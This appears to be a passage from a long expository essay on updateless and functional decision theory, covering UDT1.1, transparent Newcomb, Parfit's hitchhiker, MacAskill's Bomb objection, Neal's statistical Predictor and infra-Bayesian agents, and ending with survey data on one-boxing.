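An agent who never updates can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an AI draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and it earns a score that rewards accuracy. The best answer is the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red first ball. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. The answer after a particular sequence of draws affects the score only in worlds where that sequence occurs, so the agent can ignore the other worlds when choosing it. It can't ignore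 them in the mugging, because what Omega pays on heads depends on the agent's answer on tails.

The mathematical intuition has to fill the role of FDT's graph, and Dai left open how it works. Demski and Fox quote Soares as recalling that Dai does not endorse FDT's graphs and hopes instead for an account that applies ordinary conditional probability to an agent who is uncertain about mathematics.

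UDT also makes an agent's choices depend heavily on the probabilities she started with. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent starts out expecting to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − p) is more than $10,000 × p, that is, if p is below about 33%. If p is higher, she should refuse Omega even after she has met Omega and knows that No-mega is not coming. One critic in the thread could not see why she should use her old probabilities when she has better ones. Defenders answered that a being with the opposite habits is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. That seems reasonable for No-mega, but it relies on a judgement about the starting probabilities that UDT does not supply.

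### The repair: one policy for all inputs

Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, from February 2010, describes a flaw in UDT1. In its example, Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Under UDT1, copy 1 looks for the best output on input "1", which depends on what S returns on input "2". Nothing in the game favours A over B for either copy, so if S breaks ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy. A suitable mathematical intuition module would let UDT1 win this game, but picking the module because it wins would assume the answer.

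UDT1.1 has the agent set her input aside at first and compare whole policies:

UDT1.1: find the policy f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

The game has four policies. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn a total of $20, and the other two earn nothing. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they arrive at the same policy, say the first. Copy 1 then looks up its own number and chooses A, and copy 2 does the same and chooses B.

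UDT1.1 also helps when the copies should act alike. In an example from Demski and Fox, an agent sees a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under UDT1 she may take the $10 if she expects that her counterpart would, whereas under UDT1.1 she takes the $20. However, UDT1.1 requires a much larger search, since two actions and only 20 possible observations already give 1,048,576 policies.

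### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

Choosing a policy also leads to unusual answers when there is only one agent and she can see everything. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects her to leave the $1,000 in the first box when she sees both full. If she does see both full, CDT and EDT both value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the second at $1,000,000, so an agent who follows either theory takes both. The Predictor foresees this, so such agents nearly always find the second box empty.

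Now compare policies, with a Predictor that is right 99% of the time and an agent who takes the $1,000 if the other box is empty:

- Leave the $1,000 if both are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both if both are full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her rescue at $1,000,000. Once in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so she would refuse if she follows CDT or EDT. She knows this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there. The expected cost is $10,990 under a policy of paying and $990,000 under a policy of not paying.

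Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are the same, because in each, a predictor grants $1,000,000 to agents who will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet many people would pay the driver in one and take both boxes in the other, perhaps because dying in the desert is vivid, or because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. Either way, the mismatch is a reason to distrust quick intuitions about the boxes.

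An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000, and pays the driver, because of how she treats observations. Her graph has one node for what her decision function returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. The forecast determines which node controls her body. When she sees a full box, she intervenes on the first node but does not condition her beliefs on the box being full, so when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which the box was probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that searches over policies, as UDT1.1 does, though the simpler version gives the same answers in the problems they discuss.

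They also point out that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold in this problem, because seeing the money leads her to take both boxes and so to find less of it. It would be odd if the correct theory made an agent pay to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT does not do this when its followers would pay to bind themselves to a different choice.

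Academic philosophy had produced a similar proposal a few months before Dai's. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers the defence that agents come to grief in such cases only because they cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects it, since a case in which the agent can bind herself is a different case. In its place Meacham describes "committal decision theory", under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do:

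Choose the act picked out by the strategy CS with the highest Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w is a possible world, ic is the agent's initial degree of belief and iu is her initial utility. Her evidence still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. It is unclear what her "initial" beliefs are. Meacham suggests they could be the first beliefs she ever had, the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence, or the beliefs of an ideal subject in her position.

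Meacham admits that the rule has strange results. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. The rule also has an evidential and a causal version. Meacham notes that a follower of CDT who can bind herself would still take both boxes if the Predictor made its forecast before she was born, because nothing she does can cause the forecast. So UDT requires an agent both to choose a policy by her original beliefs and to treat the forecast as depending on that policy.

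### Bomb

MacAskill offers a case in which following such a policy looks disastrous. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead Predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated you and put a bomb in Left if it expected you to take Right. You can see the bomb in Left, and it would burn you slowly to death if you took that box. The Predictor also left a note saying that it expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

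Under CDT and EDT, you take Right and lose $100. Under FDT, you take Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. A policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while taking Right always costs $100, so Left is the better policy unless you value avoiding that death at more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶.

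MacAskill thinks this answer violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. A Bayesian might object that nobody should be fully certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a version of the principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

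A defender of FDT would do better to reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver. Once in the city, the agent knows exactly what she will get from each act, and she gets less if she pays. Anyone who thinks it rational for her to pay must therefore reject the principle, unless the only reason to pay is a moral debt. The defender can add that agents disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb, while those disposed to take Right lose $100 every time.

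That defence is correct about policies, but the case is still troubling. The person reading the note knows that she is in the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails, and that it helps only versions of her who do not exist. She might reasonably suspect the note is false or the Predictor is less reliable than she thought, since either is far more likely than such an error. But MacAskill's description rules out both possibilities, so she should take Left and die only if she should still judge her act by the odds she faced before she read the note. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging has accepted the same reasoning with only $100 at stake.

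### Dai's doubts in 2023

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and wrote that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. Dai then softened this criticism, not remembering having objected to that framing when reading drafts of MIRI's papers. UDT had looked like an advance early on because it appeared to solve several problems at once.

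Newcomb's problem was one motivation for updateless decision theory (UDT), but Dai first thought along updateless lines because of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe when you are unsure which observer you are. An agent who follows UDT does not have to decide how likely she is to be one copy of herself or another. She picks the policy that does best by her values across all the copies, so different views about anthropic probability become different preferences. By 2023 Dai was asking whether that was right and where such preferences would come from.

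Two of the other problems on Dai's 2023 list concern agents who predict each other. In the first, which Dai calls 2TDT-1CDT, a few followers of CDT hide among followers of TDT or UDT, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. As in the contest among Omega's AIs described earlier, the TDT agents cooperate and the CDT agents gain by defecting. With the same payoffs and a large population in which 10% follow CDT, the TDT agents average 4.5 and the CDT agents 5.5. A CDT agent who knows all this would not want to adopt TDT, which weakens the argument that agents would choose FDT or UDT if they could. One commenter thought the problem minor, because you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choices match theirs. That explains the CDT agents' advantage, but it doesn't give them a reason to adopt TDT.

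The second problem, logical updatelessness, arises because agents learn by calculating as well as by observing. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent has the same reason to favour a policy of paying as she had with the coin. If she then calculates that it is odd, she must set aside that result, just as she set aside the result of the coin flip. But she has to choose her policy from some starting state of mathematical knowledge. She needs to know enough to tell which policies are good, but the more she knows, the more likely she is to know the digit already.

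Bargaining makes this worse. An agent who commits to a tough demand before thinking about her opponent may leave the opponent no better option than to give in. Each side has a reason to commit earlier, with less thought, and their demands may end up incompatible. Dai called this a commitment race and saw no clear way to make the obvious form of logical updatelessness work. A researcher replied that he and Demski had spent some months on a formal version using logical induction and had also run into commitment races.

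### The infra-Bayesian programme

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, was more hopeful. An infra-Bayesian agent has some hypotheses to which it assigns no probabilities, and it judges each policy by how well the policy does under the worst of them. In replies to Dai, Kosoy agreed that the problems were open but argued that progress on theories of learning agents had strengthened the case for UDT's central intuition, though not for any of its old formal versions.

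For the game with hidden CDT agents, Kosoy described an unfinished idea called infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent starts by seeking her best possible payoff and gradually lowers her demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members want. Three identical hagglers would all cooperate, but very different ones might all defect. Kosoy thought that a CDT agent could switch to at least one form of haggling without doing any worse, which would partly answer Dai's puzzle. Kosoy also corrected some of these claims during the exchange. One way to reconcile the wider theory with human values would be to accept that experiences worse than death do not matter, but Kosoy strongly dislikes this option. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

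In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind for simple decision problems. Its way of updating resembles UDT. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent keeps their value by adding it to a running constant, so it ranks its policies the same way after the observation as before.

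Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses how often to one-box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that policy. Raising the rate of one-boxing by one percentage point raises the chance of a full box by (2α − 1) points and lowers the chance of taking the extra $1 by one point. One-boxing is therefore best when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or when α is above 55%. The agent took one box above that level and two boxes below it, so it earned the highest possible average reward throughout.

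This shows that a program can choose by policy and benefit from it, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. The agent already knew the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent with the same information that compared policies by their average reward would have done equally well.

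## How the predictor works, and where the dispute stood in 2026

The arguments for FDT and UDT mostly assume a Predictor that models how the agent reasons. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a Predictor could predict accurately without such a model. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, it could rely on the agent's nationality alone. It could also use the agent's past choices, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour so that the agent will struggle to leave it behind.

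None of these Predictors computes the agent's decision function. She would still be Scottish if her function returned a different output. So under FDT she should apparently treat the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and take both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT leads to two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares used to motivate the theory. Demski suggests that they could accept this. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the Predictor ran a simulation.

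MacAskill also describes a gradual series of cases. In the first, a physical condition inclines people to one-box and also causes money to be in their opaque box. Under FDT, one should take both boxes. In another, someone inspects people for the condition and puts money in the box of anyone who has it. This inspector looks like a Predictor, so under FDT one should presumably one-box. Between these cases are inspectors who half understand what they are doing, or barely understand it at all. The answer must switch somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make the difference.

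The switch is less strange if dependence comes in degrees. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better under FDT whenever that output, compared with two-boxing, would raise the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If this effect grows gradually along the series, the two options are worth the same at the point where the answer switches. But nobody can yet calculate the effect for the intermediate cases, because FDT lacks a method for constructing its graph.

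### A Newcomb problem that could happen

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers rarely say how the Predictor works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a Predictor that needs no new technology. This Predictor sorts people into categories, using facts such as their education, height and brain volume, and learns how often people in each category one-box.

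The Predictor has to deceive people to collect its data. It tells a first group that it is already, say, 70% accurate, perhaps bribing others to vouch for this, and watches what the group chooses. If those choices would not allow 70% accuracy, it tries a lower figure on a new group, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the Predictor always forecast the more common choice, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right 77% of the time. With the usual prizes, these figures imply the following average winnings:

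| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall because 73% of them belong to the favoured category, compared with 11% of two-boxers. Within each category, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead, because the Predictor treats everyone in a category alike. The smoking lesion problem involves the same kind of confounding.

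EDT and CDT disagree here only if the agent's choice gives her new evidence about the forecast. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy student takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. The oracle had asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and her classmates had scoffed at a one-boxer. She could therefore tell before choosing that the opaque box was empty, so even under EDT she should have taken both.

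Neal calculates that the conflict between EDT and CDT remains if people do not know their category, or if they know it but have no idea how its members tend to choose. It can also remain when people know something about how the categories differ. In one example with an advertised accuracy of 70%, a person who knows that she is in a category containing 20% of the population should estimate the accuracy at 63% in her own case. That is still well above 50.05%, the threshold above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. The main threat to the conflict is private knowledge, because someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that the Predictor's data cover people like her.

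A little experimental evidence suggests that such predictions are possible. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT, which did not actually exist, had predicted their choices, and 65% of them one-boxed. Afterwards, the experimenters found a simple rule, based on the participants' earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people, and that the stakes were only about a dollar.

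### One forecast for everyone

Neal argues for two-boxing against this Predictor through a series of cases that starts with the smoking lesion. He first changes the lesion so that it affects how people make decisions but not their desires. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason as causal theorists do. The lesion no longer produces an urge that the agent could notice, so the tickle defence does not apply. Neal thinks she should still smoke.

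Next comes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. An agent who gives each possibility even odds, and considers herself typical, calculates:

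P(most people one-box | I one-box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she two-boxes, she should think it 80% likely that most people two-box. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000, so she one-boxes. Yet either everyone's opaque box is full or nobody's is, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

Neal then returns to individual forecasts with the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The Predictor is right 80% of the time, and nobody knows which differences it relies on. Neal argues that if the agent knew exactly what linked her choice to the forecast, she would see that two-boxing was better. Since this would be true whatever the links were, he concludes that two-boxing is also better when she does not know them. He suspects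 that some people one-box because there are too many possible links to picture clearly.

Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles the impersonal Newcomb problem more than the standard one. Lewis treated each prisoner as a rough replica of the other, but a prisoner's partner would be an equally good replica of anyone else of the same type. If people from one population play in random pairs, defectors average $1,000 more than cooperators.

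Neal also uses voting to make EDT look unattractive. In the example, a conscientious person supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people are conservative. She takes her decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for her candidate. Under EDT, staying at home can therefore be the better choice, even if voting is no burden to her.

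### The evidentialist reply

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects the step from known causes to unknown ones. Neal discusses Ahmed's reply to an argument by John Pollock. In Pollock's story, a gene influences people's choices, the Predictor bases its forecast on that gene, and a $500 test would reveal which variant the agent has. Once she knew the result, she should take both boxes, whichever variant she had. Pollock concludes that she should skip the test and take both boxes now.

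Ahmed answers that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her choice is evidence of what the box contains only before it. It can therefore be rational to one-box without the test and two-box with it, unless one assumes from the start that only causal facts matter. This reply is fair, because Neal's step from known to unknown causes is a dominance argument, which persuades only people who already accept that causal independence is enough to justify dominance reasoning.

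Neal objects to the reply on the grounds that someone who follows EDT in the altered smoking lesion problem would pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which seems irrational. But whether she would do this depends on what paying for the test reveals about her. Suppose it reveals nothing, half of all people have the lesion, and the other figures are those used earlier. Refraining is then worth $892,000 under EDT, while taking the test and smoking is worth $501,000 less the fee. She would refuse even a free test, to keep the good news that refraining brings. That is hardly more attractive, so EDT has an unattractive result here either way.

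### When the Predictor is nearly perfect

Statistics about categories of people could not predict choices with an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, because a person's choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory or whether her pencil breaks while she works out the sums. Neal argues that a Predictor could foresee such things only by simulating her thoughts and surroundings in detail.

He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system's processes do and not on what it is made of. On this view the simulation is conscious, and the agent cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, a follower of CDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by

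0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So she takes one box because of what her choice may cause. The argument requires her to care about the real person even if she is the simulation. If she didn't care, she would take both boxes as usual, though Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can never be sure she is not the real person. He also doubts that people could be simulated this well, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy.

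Neal adds a version in which the Predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best plan is then to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. Neal thinks this refutes the idea that the person and her simulations must all make the same choice. But the result is not a problem for FDT, because a decision function could return a probability.

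Neal thinks his analysis leaves little need for FDT. Against a Predictor that uses categories, FDT may recommend two-boxing, which leaves its followers as poor as CDT's. It may instead recommend one-boxing because the earlier participants had decision functions too, but Neal calls the supposition this requires "rather extravagant". Against a Predictor that uses a conscious simulation, CDT already recommends one-boxing. FDT would be needed only if the Predictor's model were too accurate to count as statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious, and Neal says it is hard to know whether any such model exists.

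Prediction without simulation may be possible in more cases than Neal suggests. A Predictor could tell from reading a short computer program, without running it, that it will return "one box", and Parfit's driver presumably simulates nobody. Neal sets artificial agents aside because the standard problem is about human beings, but Dai framed UDT as a theory for artificial agents.

### What it means to do better

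One-boxers have long asked two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" because most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, quotes Ahmed's remark that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

Causal theorists reply that the Predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers are poor because their opaque boxes were empty, and one-boxing would have left them with nothing. The table of categories supports this reply for a statistical Predictor, since two-boxers get more money than one-boxers whom the Predictor treated the same way. The reply is weaker when the Predictor models the agent's reasoning, because her way of choosing then helps determine whether her opaque box is full.

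Two-boxers reply that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 and knew it. Ahmed argues that causal theorists also knowingly forgo money in Newcomb insurance, a problem that Neal examines. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

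If the Predictor is more than 75% accurate, followers of both theories bet that it was right. A causal theorist who one-boxes and makes that bet gains $125 or loses $75, depending on the forecast. Had she two-boxed and bet that the forecast was wrong, she would have gained $175 or lost $25, which is $50 better either way. If she two-boxes and bets that the forecast was right, reversing both choices would also have left her $50 better off. Neal replies that no realistic Predictor could run this game, because a causal theorist planning both steps would keep changing her mind and become unpredictable. But if imaginary cases count, Ahmed's case shows that a sure loss is awkward for CDT too.

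Part of the disagreement is about what a decision theory should evaluate. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT achieves the most utility without saying whether they mean over a lifetime, on average over repeated problems, or across possible worlds. He distinguishes the standard for a right act from the procedure an agent should follow. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a good player follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards for acts, whereas FDT often looks like a procedure. The best procedure depends on the world the agent is in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other theory would be better to follow.

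MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to characters. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if it is better to be someone who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person you are. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* describes the philosopher Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is valuable. When applied to dispositions, this approach favours one-boxing even if both boxes are transparent.

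Demski proposed a more exact measure for FDT: expected utility calculated with the agent's initial probabilities. MacAskill objected with an example in which someone expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. By her initial probabilities, she should apparently still choose avocado. Demski replied that the measure applies to policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" was always a better policy than "eat avocado". This reply answers the sandwich example but not MacAskill's bomb example.

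Sjölander proposes judging every decision theory by the same measure, the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education. If people's beliefs are accurate and the theory affects them only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT. In Newcomb's problem the second condition can fail, because a person's theory may also affect the forecast.

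Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and p the probability that the Predictor expects two-boxing under the theory in question:

- Everyone follows CDT: x + z × (1 − p(CDT))
- Everyone follows EDT: z × (1 − p(EDT))

CDT does better if p(CDT) − p(EDT) is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the Predictor relies only on facts that would stay the same if the agent changed theories, such as age, the difference is zero and CDT earns $1,000 more. If the Predictor can detect which theory the agent follows, perhaps from brain activity or eye movements, EDT does much better.

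On this measure, FDT would have an advantage if its followers two-boxed against MacAskill's Scottish-or-English Predictor and one-boxed against one that modelled their reasoning, because they would match the better of CDT and EDT each time. But the measure depends on when people are taught the theory. If the Predictor collected its statistics after everyone in Scotland had learned to one-box, its forecasts for Scots would change too. The measure also shows only which theory to spread, which is a question about dispositions rather than acts.

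### What philosophers think, and the standing of FDT

Of the 1,071 philosophers counted in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39% towards two-boxing, while 31% gave another answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

Decision theorists lean much further towards two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis of the same survey, reports that 21% of 48 decision theorists favoured one box and 73% favoured two. It gives the gap as 58 points, but these figures differ by 52, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. The specialists may be right because they have thought about the problem for longer, but people who find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to enter the field. The sample is also small.

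FDT reached a leading academic journal in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares. Sjölander criticises the paper for saying that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right and CDT gets both wrong, without defining what it means for a theory to do well.

The argument also continued online. Posts that link to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* include *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025), *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), and *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (July 2026). MacAskill had observed in 2019 that academic decision theorists had written very little about FDT in public. By August 2026, Neal was calling it an interesting alternative to CDT and EDT, though he doubted that any problem required it.
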